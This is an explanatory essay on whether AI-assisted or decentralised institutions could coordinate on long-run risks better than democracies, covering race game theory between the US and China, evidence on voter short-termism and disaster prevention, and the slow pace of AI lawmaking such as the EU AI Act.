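# Can AI-assisted governance and decentralised institutions coordinate better than current democracies on long-run risks?

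## What is being compared

Some technologies can cause harm that appears only years later or that cannot be reversed. Preventing such harm usually requires several governments or companies to act together before any damage is visible. Critics doubt that elected governments can manage this, and the proposals for doing better fall broadly into two groups. One uses AI to help people forecast, deliberate, bargain and monitor each other. The other spreads decisions across institutions that have no single centre. Whether either would outperform today's democracies depends on the evidence and on what counts as good performance.

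The race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) is a simple example of the difficulty. Even if both governments preferred a slower, safer race, neither would dare to slow down first, because the other might use the time to pull ahead. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies described the same problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central complaint, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories asked Washington to help develop the tools for a slowdown, but not for the slowdown itself. In September, the head of the AI company Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers should already be pacing,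 which means holding back the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up.

Superintelligence is a long-run risk, meaning a possible harm whose worst effects are years or generations away, or one that nobody could undo, even if it happened next year. The race to build it is also a coordination problem, a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, so all can end up worse off than they need be. Some problems are only one of these. A country that neglects its own sea walls faces a long-run risk that involves no rival. Drivers choosing which side of the road to use have a coordination problem, but its consequences are immediate.

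### Two games with different cures

Game theory has two standard models of the race. Each power chooses to race or to pace, and the table gives each outcome's score for that power.

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races, the other paces | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

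In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang bring the same game into the debate on AI-assisted deliberation. Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing then earns 4*p* on average, and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is the better bet only if 4*p* is larger than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed two thirds. A power that thinks its rival equally likely to pace or race expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. Two governments can therefore race solely because each doubts that the other will pace, even though both like mutual pacing best.

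If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now earns 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. The 4*p* from restraint could exceed that only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a power certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing, scoring 5 instead of 4. Both powers therefore race, and each gets 2. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a matrix of this kind in order to dispute it, and warns against reading anything into the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to tell the two games apart, but the two-thirds threshold depends on the sizes of the scores.

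Any assurance that the other side is pacing can solve a stag hunt, provided it raises *p* above the threshold for each side. Inspection can also lower the threshold. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough that pacing alone scores 1 instead of 0, pacing is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. Amodei's plan begins with inspection by outside evaluators, who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed only to this step. The next steps are common limits among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, and both require other parties to take part.

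In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even with perfect information about its rival, so avoiding a race requires someone to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for racing makes racing alone worth less than mutual pacing, which turns the game back into a stag hunt. If the penalty exceeds two points, pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It is hard to see who would impose such a penalty on states. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the obstacles: no global authority can enforce an agreement, developers can copy and modify a model's files, and they can train new models covertly.

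Repetition can sometimes sustain cooperation without an enforcer. Suppose the powers face the same choice every year, and each would respond to a betrayal by racing forever. A power that cheats then gains one point once and loses two in every later year, so pacing can hold as long as each side values a point next year at least a third as much as a point today. Cooperation breaks down if the first to cheat wins so decisively that there is no next round, which many advocates of racing expect of superintelligence.

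### The dispute over the payoffs

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts by modelling the race between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this model, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that sees itself losing has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system able to overwhelm a foreign army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in command would hold more power at home than democratic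 checks could contain. A government that takes all this seriously should prefer mutual restraint and race only if it believes others will. This is a good argument against a government that accepts the premise, but a much weaker one against a government that expects gradual, manageable gains from AI. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also arrive at a stag hunt, but from milder premises about the gains from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes about rivals' intentions.

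*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates which game applies instead of assuming one. It models two states that either race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains, how far one state leads, and how sure anyone is that superintelligence is possible. When losing the race looks worse than catastrophe, both states race, and the prisoner's dilemma falls inside this region. When catastrophe looks bad enough, both pause without a treaty. Between these two regions are a stag hunt and a region where the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Assurance doesn't help in that last region, because inspecting the laggard would only confirm that it was racing.

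*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. Two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels either can happen, much as in a stag hunt. Patience and faster safety research both favour pacing. Secrecy discourages it, because a firm that can hide its newest systems can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The players are profit-seeking firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

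Much therefore depends on how dangerous the governments think the technology is. Their public statements in September 2026 were discouraging. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", likened the fears to hoaxes, and gave as a reason that America was "leading China by a lot". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Taken at face value, these statements suggest that neither government ranks mutual pacing first. If so, they are not in a stag hunt, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still race. They could be in a prisoner's dilemma, or they may prefer even a mutual race to mutual pacing.

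Perhaps these statements should not be taken quite at face value, because leaders also use statements to bargain. That same month, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*).

A government's payoffs also differ from its citizens'. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could nonetheless come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, one reason is that lost sovereignty can look certain and immediate, while catastrophe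 looks like only a future probability. The games take the payoffs as given, but political institutions help produce them, so the quality of those institutions matters before any bargaining starts.

### AI-assisted, decentralised, democratic

AI-assisted governance is public decision-making in which AI forecasts, summarises, mediates, negotiates or monitors while people keep the authority to decide. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using AI to advise and oversee leaders without replacing them. Its examples include flagging misconduct by politicians and helping organisations strike deals.

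An AI system is advising if a person with authority can read its output, reject it and answer for the result, and deciding if its output takes effect without that person's approval. Team Mirai, a Japanese political party founded in 2025, uses AI to advise. In the process described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a chatbot questions a citizen about a problem and drafts a proposal. The party receives the summary only if the citizen confirms it, and elected lawmakers choose what to submit to the legislature.

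The boundary between advising and deciding is less clear in practice. *Supercooperation* describes a workshop held in Seoul in July 2026, where participants heard about an AI moderator that had interviewed 81,000 people. It had not been given any decision to make, but some participants objected that it still held real power, because it chose what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers. An official who has no time to check such a summary is hardly making the decision, even if they are formally responsible for it.

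In a decentralised institution, many bodies or members decide under shared rules, and no single authority can command the rest. Democracy is a separate matter of whether the people affected have an equal say and can remove those who govern them. New Zealand is democratic but fairly centralised, because one elected chamber can change nearly any law. Switzerland is both democratic and decentralised, with strong cantons and frequent referendums. A one-party state with a strong central government is neither. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose money and rules run on blockchain software, may have no central authority and still give most of the votes to whoever holds the most tokens. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the effect of DAOs on democratic accountability as an open question.

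No central authority governs the American–Chinese race, and that is a large part of the problem. Dispersing power without effective shared rules does not resolve the stag hunt. When the least careful party determines the danger to everyone (a weakest-link risk), each additional independent decision-maker is one more who might race.

### Five tests and a fair match

The comparison uses five tests. Foresight means noticing a danger, and giving it proper weight, before the harm is visible. Agreement means that parties who want different things can settle on a common course. Commitment means that they keep to it later, even when breaking it would benefit them or a new government has taken office. Speed means acting before the danger becomes too great for the remedy to work. Correction with public consent means that the people affected can discover a mistake, reverse it and replace those responsible.

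An institution can do well on one test and badly on another, as summit diplomacy shows. In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, which passes the test of agreement. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The promise fails the test of commitment because, without a stated procedure, an inspector has nothing to check.

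The tests also conflict with each other. A rule that no later government can break is a strong commitment, but it also can't be corrected if it turns out to be wrong. Consultation takes time that a fast-moving danger may not allow. There is no obvious way to weigh these qualities against each other, and a single overall score would hide the choice of weights.

Working democracies should be compared with working alternatives, and ideal designs with other ideal designs. Comparing a real parliament, with its lobbyists and its next election, to an AI mediator that exists mostly on paper would unfairly favour the mediator. A perfected futarchy, in which voters choose goals and prediction markets are used to choose policies, should be compared with a democracy that has equally perfected protections for future generations. The records of working systems are very unequal. Democracies have long histories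 full of documented failures, while many of the AI tools have only been piloted, often on questions where little was at stake. The people closest to these tools are also cautious about them. At the Seoul workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements, and the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the statement they agreed on most widely was that the incentives of real politics will defeat most of today's AI tools for cooperation.

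Many of the proposals would also operate inside a democracy. For those, the sensible comparison is between the same parliament, ministry or assembly with and without the tool.

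## Do elections make governments neglect the future?

Political short-termism is a government's tendency to give future consequences less weight than its citizens would on reflection. The usual explanation is that elections cause it. Voters reward benefits they can see now, so politicians who want to stay in office provide them. Most of the people with a stake in the distant future cannot vote because they have not been born. Prevention also tends to burden a few organised groups heavily, while each person who benefits gains too little to campaign for it. Many scholars have argued on roughly these grounds that democracies cannot deal effectively with long-term problems, according to *Future Publics* (MacKenzie, 2013).

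If elections do make governments neglect the future, better forecasts would not help much, because a government that saw a danger clearly would still lose votes by acting on it.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence about voters comes from natural disasters in the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes. They compared each county with itself over time, after removing nationwide changes in each year, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods does not distort the result.

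Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. An increase in a county's relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Federal budgets fitted these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

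To estimate what this cost the public, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They estimated that 1% more preparedness spending reduced damage by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the extra 1% saved about $49.4 million. It cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than that, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Assuming 4% interest and 6% wear a year, each cycle's saving is worth about a third less than the one before, and the savings total about $15 per dollar spent.

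These figures are uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 saved per cycle for each dollar spent. The figures are also averages, and if governments do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less than the average one. Still, even at the bottom of the range, the average dollar saves more than a dollar, so the finding of underinvestment does not depend on the exact estimate.

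It is less clear that the voters were short-sighted in the ordinary sense. If they were, spending just before an election should have won more votes than spending two years earlier, and it did not. Nor did voters reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. But it mattered who received the money, since relief won votes when it went directly to individuals and not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward prevention that reached them personally. Later work on that question is mixed. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* concludes that they can, based on a Mexico City programme that helped households withstand water shortages. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no overall gain for incumbents from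 California's temporary ban on insurers dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire.

The main challenge to the pessimistic view of voters comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Gilens and colleagues also found that voters approved 82% of the 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of all legislative referendums over a similar period.

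Eleven referendums are a small sample, and some of them followed a disaster. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to. People learn about prevention spending from a survey or ballot paper, but in an ordinary election they have to find out about it themselves, and a flood that a levee prevented rarely makes the news. Voters may well want prevention and still fail to reward it. Politicians would then gain as few votes from it as if voters didn't care, but publicity could help, which it wouldn't if voters were indifferent.

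### Impatience or distrust

Voters prefer benefits to arrive sooner. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose repeatedly between two life-saving policies that differed in cost, lives saved and how long the benefits would take. Among respondents aged 55 and over, a policy that delivered its benefits in 50 years was 19 percentage points less likely to be chosen than one that did so within ten. For a delay of 100 years, the gap was 32 points.

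Barnfield found no sharp drop in support at the point where respondents expected to be dead, as there should have been if selfishness explained this. The number of lives also mattered much more than the date, and people preferred a large benefit later to a small one soon. The policies were imaginary and required no sacrifice from them, so the experiment probably overstates their concern for the future somewhat. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that voters care only about their own lifetimes.

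Doubt about future benefits better explains much of the impatience. *Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012), an experiment on public opinion, traced the preference for early benefits largely to uncertainty about the long term. A person may value a safe reservoir in 2050 as much as one today and still oppose a tax to build it, because a later government could spend the money on something else. Suppose the reservoir is worth $300 to her and the tax is $200. She should support the tax only if she thinks the chance of delivery is above two thirds.

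Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that voters' support for public investment depends on whether the institutions in charge seem likely to deliver it. If they are right, much of what looks like short-sightedness in voters is a reasonable response to governments that don't reliably keep their commitments.

### What politicians think voters want

Politicians respond to electoral incentives. Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8% more disaster relief for each percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. But there is less evidence that an approaching election makes politicians think in the short term.

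Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, tested whether politicians favour short-term policies when an election is near. Over three years, they asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada what to do about a failing bridge. A quick repair would last ten years, while a replacement would last at least 60 but mean five years of detours and angry commuters during construction. Because towns in different provinces vote at different times, and many of the politicians answered in more than one year, the researchers could compare choices made close to an election with choices made far from one. They found no measurable difference between the two.

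Politicians who thought that voters look to the long term were significantly more willing to replace the bridge, but 48% of those asked leaned towards the view that voters focus on the short term. This is a correlation, and some politicians may have attributed their own outlook to the public. The view that voters are short-sighted also seems too pessimistic. King's College London's *Politicians hold pessimistic view of voters' capabilities* describes a study of almost 1,000 politicians and 12,000 citizens in 11 democracies, which found that politicians consistently think voters are more short-sighted than citizens consider themselves to be. Citizens may overestimate their own foresight, but 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators also typically underestimate public interest in preparing for disasters.

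In Sweden, electoral pressure seems to encourage governments to invest for the future. Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, surveyed 3,925 local councillors about environmentally friendly investments, and most thought that competitive elections encourage such spending. Municipal accounts support this view, showing higher investment in years when the governing parties faced strong competition. Investment was also higher after a budget surplus, when a council could invest without raising taxes or cutting anything. However, voters can see a bridge or a park as soon as construction starts, and Swedish municipalities may borrow to build them. Earlier research cited by Cronert and Nyman found that Portuguese municipalities, by contrast, cut investment in favour of more visible spending when they expected a close election. Competition seems to favour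 whatever voters will notice, whether or not it is good for the future, and a government that prevents an AI accident has no comparable result to show them.

Elected governments have nonetheless imposed costs for the sake of benefits decades away. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, studies this through pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions are a good test because a government can either start saving now or leave the bill to future workers. According to Jacobs, a government making such an investment must believe it can survive the electoral risk, be able to predict that the investment will pay off, and have the institutional capacity to carry it through.

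Canada cleared all three hurdles in its 1998 reform, which raised workers' and employers' contributions steeply over a few years to build up a fund. The United States raised payroll taxes and the future retirement age in 1983, but only when its main pension fund was close to running out and both parties could share the blame. Jacobs classes that case as "investment as last resort". Pensions are also easier to forecast than most long-run risks, since everyone who will retire in 2060 is already alive and actuaries can count them. The second hurdle is much higher for an unprecedented technology.

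### People who cannot vote

People born in 2150 cannot vote today under any electoral system, and whether their absence matters depends on how much living voters care about them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game to test this in *Cooperating with the future*. A "generation" of five players shares a pool of 100 units, and each player may take up to 20, which are exchanged for real money. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation; otherwise, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another. Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones, so a purely selfish player takes 20.

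When players decided individually, the pools collapsed, even though 68% of players cooperated by taking ten units or fewer. Of the 18 pools whose games went on to a second generation, only 4 survived the first, and no fourth generation inherited a full pool. Hauser and colleagues then had each generation vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and all of them received the median proposal. With voting, all 20 pools survived in every generation.

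A rough calculation shows why voting helped. Suppose that one greedy player is enough to exhaust the pool when people act alone. If 68% of players are cooperative, a random group of five consists entirely of cooperators only about 15% of the time. A median vote needs just three cooperators, which a group would have about 81% of the time even if nobody behaved differently. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, which lifts the chance to almost 99%. Hauser and colleagues attribute the increase in cooperators to players who are willing to hold back as long as others can't take advantage of them.

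Voting reliably preserved the pool only when it bound everyone. In another version of the game, the vote bound only three of the five members of each generation, and the other two could take what they liked. If the three settled on ten units each, one outsider taking 20 would bring the total to the limit of 50, and the pool would collapse if the other outsider took anything. When Hauser and colleagues simulated long runs from the players' actual decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. They compare the partial version to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries. A democracy deciding whether to restrain its own AI companies is in much the same position as the three voters, because its citizens can bind each other but not a foreign rival.

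The game differed from an election in that the stakes were small, the players voted on the policy itself, and everyone knew exactly how much the group could safely take. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) tested whether voting still works without that certainty. Its 415 players faced a limit of 40 units, but some knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Voting still sustained the pools. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which cooperation could fall when players elected representatives to decide for them. Majority rule can therefore protect people who have no vote if most voters are decent, but the protection may weaken when elected politicians make the decision. Commissioners for future generations are one attempt to strengthen it.

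### Who pays for prevention

Concentrated costs could defeat a good policy. For example, a safety rule might cost five companies $1 billion each and save 100 million people $100 each. The public would gain twice as much as the companies lost. Yet each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting the rule, while hardly any citizen would spend a weekend defending it.

This applies to rules that restrict an industry, such as limits on carbon emissions or on training powerful AI systems, but not to all prevention. The costs of flood defences are spread thinly across taxpayers in a whole state or country, while the benefits go mainly to people who live near the river. In 2006, California's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, with most of the money going to levees in the Central Valley. Healy and Malhotra report that 67% of voters in Los Angeles County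 supported it, although they would gain little directly. Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans the year before, which surely increased support.

Industries can also influence governments that don't hold elections. A state-owned coal company can lobby a ruling party in private, and its opponents may not be free to organise or publish. Industries can donate to campaigns only where there are elections, but the imbalance between a few who would lose a lot and many who would each gain a little exists under any government.

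### Democracies and autocracies compared

There is little evidence that unelected governments take better care of the future than elected ones, though fair comparisons are difficult. If elections were the main cause of neglect, we would expect unelected governments to do better.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because newspapers report the hunger and governments fear the voters. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people while officials reported inflated harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. Independent India has had no famine on that scale. Critics cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as counterexamples, since people starved there under elected governments. More importantly, Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's everyday death rate was so much higher than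 China's that it caused more extra deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine had. Indian democracy was good at preventing sudden starvation but much worse at preventing slow, familiar deprivation, which is a discouraging precedent for risks that build up quietly.

Democracies also lose fewer people to natural disasters. The economist Matthew Kahn found this in 2005, using deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. He also found fewer deaths in richer countries, although disasters struck them just as often. Rich countries can pay for stronger buildings and earlier warnings, and they are more often democratic, so wealth may explain some of the difference between democracies and other countries. State capacity, meaning a government's ability to raise taxes, staff its agencies and carry out its decisions, may also explain some of it, because a building code does little good in any country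 where inspectors take bribes.

Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies. Democracy scores alone accounted for 36% of the variation, and the link held after they controlled for national income, inequality, corruption and several other differences. But their energy index also covers security of supply and access to power, so a high score does not necessarily mean a country is protecting the climate. In 2009, Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries and found that democracies made stronger climate commitments but did not clearly do better on emissions.

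COVID-19 is the most recent comparison and the hardest to interpret. China reported very few deaths for almost three years, while the United States lost more than a million people. But New Zealand and Taiwan, both democracies, also kept deaths low for a long time. China then dropped its controls within weeks at the end of 2022, when many of its oldest citizens lacked full vaccination. It reported fewer than 100,000 hospital deaths from the wave that followed, while outside estimates were well above a million. China's government could act quickly and stick to a policy, but it was poor at changing course safely and at telling the public what had happened.

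Official death counts can make a secretive government look competent, so researchers prefer excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring. For 2020 and 2021, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide, compared with about 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Even excess deaths are partly guesswork where governments publish few records. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, who compared 177 countries in 2022, found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other, while official ratings of pandemic preparedness predicted very little. Trust may help democracies function and also help people follow health advice, so researchers who compare countries without accounting for trust could mistake its effects for those of elections.

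These comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that removing elections would make governments more far-sighted, though they don't prove that elections do. An autocrat has no more reason than a voter to notice a disaster that was prevented, and people not yet born have no say under autocracy either. Autocrats may expect to rule for longer, but many spend their time guarding against coups and buying the loyalty of insiders, and their officials have good reason to hide bad news.

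Elections add a bias towards benefits that voters can see and believe in. This bias weakens democracies' foresight, and politicians make it worse by underestimating the public. Since much of it comes from missing information and doubtful promises, a democracy can reduce it without giving up elections. Rivals outside its control pose a separate problem, because even a patient electorate with an honest government can't protect the future alone if one of them can exhaust a shared resource.

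## Can lawmaking keep up with fast technology?

A government can see a danger, care about it and still act too late, because technology sometimes changes faster than the law that governs it. Legal scholars call this gap the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. This leaves some problems under outdated rules and others with no real oversight.

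Legislating earlier has its own difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. A society can control a technology easily when it is new, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so or to choose the right controls. Once the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" because businesses and customers depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several ways Collingridge suggested around this, including keeping alternatives available, choosing designs that tolerate error and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. For example, a country with twenty small power stations of different designs can close one that proves dangerous, but it may have to keep a dangerous station running if that is its only one.

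The historical record is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that regulation of pollution and safety has usually lagged behind and then caught up. Rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up, but regulators already understood what burning fuel gives off. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to understand but easier to control, since competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities and could build in several layers of protection. The article counts catching up late as a success only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse in the meantime. It also finds risks harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined, which fairly describes general-purpose AI.

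### Where the time goes

A government's response time has four parts: noticing the danger, agreeing what to do, passing a law and enforcing it. Together, these have to take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible after the first warning. The European Union's AI Act shows how long each part can take.

| Stage | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | From the European Commission's white paper on AI (February 2020) to its proposed law (April 2021) | 14 |
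| Agreeing | From the proposal to a political deal between Parliament and Council (December 2023) | 32 |
| Enacting | From the deal to the Act's entry into force (August 2024) | 8 |
| Enforcing | From entry into force to the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (December 2027) | 40 |

The total delay is nearly eight years. The starting point is debatable, since researchers had warned about AI long before 2020, and some parts of the Act took effect sooner. Formally passing the law accounts for very little of the delay, since enacting the agreed text immediately would have saved less than eight months. Agreement and enforcement take up about three quarters of the time.

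AI can change a great deal in that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force. At that rate, time horizons would double almost eleven times while a similar law was being made, an increase of roughly 1,800 times. If models could manage one-hour tasks when the law was proposed, they would manage tasks lasting about a working year when it came into force.

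This illustration uses today's rate and doesn't describe what happened between 2021 and 2024. METR's first estimate, published in 2025, put the doubling time at about seven months, which would give fewer than six doublings. The current estimate seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

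A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's figures for its own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed, and the gap is growing. But even if the true doubling time were a year, task length would still grow almost tenfold in 39 months, and lawmakers would be writing rules for systems much weaker than the ones those rules ended up governing.

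### What happened to the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risks of their use. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added the missing chapter during negotiations. The Act's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026.

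The main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, were also due to start in August 2026. The plan was to let companies show compliance by following technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026.

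By then, the EU had amended the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the start date to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release announcing the amendment, quotes a Cypriot minister who said it showed that Europe could act with "unity, ambition and speed". The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. That took about eight months, compared with 39 for the original law. Postponing duties is probably easier to agree on than creating them, because the companies that would fight a new duty welcome a delay.

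Critics disagree about what went wrong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* describes the Act as slow but possibly also premature, since it could commit institutions to an approach that doesn't suit how AI develops. Enforcement is also uneven. National authorities gained their powers in August 2026 but, according to the Data Protection Report (2026), can use them only where member states have set up the authorities.

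### American law before July 2026

Until July 2026, the United States had no general federal law on the safety of advanced AI, though governments have done more since then. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills proposed in the Congress that sat from 2023 to January 2025. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, but that law concerns intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI.

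Presidents acted faster. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. An executive order is fast but a weak commitment, because the next president can cancel it with a signature.

The states did more. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A milder successor, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. METR's guide to frontier AI rules covers both laws and Illinois' SB 315. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in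 2024, but in 2025 it postponed the start from February to June 2026.

SB 53 took less than a third as long as the AI Act, or a little over half as long counting from the introduction of the earlier bill that failed. It was faster partly because it requires less, mostly disclosure. Its legal future is also uncertain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

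### When democracies moved quickly

Democracies can legislate in days. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The bill was more than 300 pages long, and the House of Commons completed all its stages in a single day. It gave ministers power to close premises, restrict gatherings and postpone local elections.

The vaccine programmes were more impressive. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Vaccines normally take years, partly because each step starts only after the previous one ends. In 2020, governments paid for the steps to overlap. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, funded factories and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, while regulators examined trial data as it arrived. Researchers had also been working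 on the underlying methods for years, and the virus was spreading so fast that trials produced clear results within months.

Part of this speed would be hard to repeat for a long-run risk. People in Britain were already dying by the time Parliament debated the Coronavirus Bill, so the danger was obvious and agreeing to act took days. Overlapping the steps is easier to copy, though it doesn't always work. The EU's AI standards were late even though it commissioned them more than a year before the AI Act came into force.

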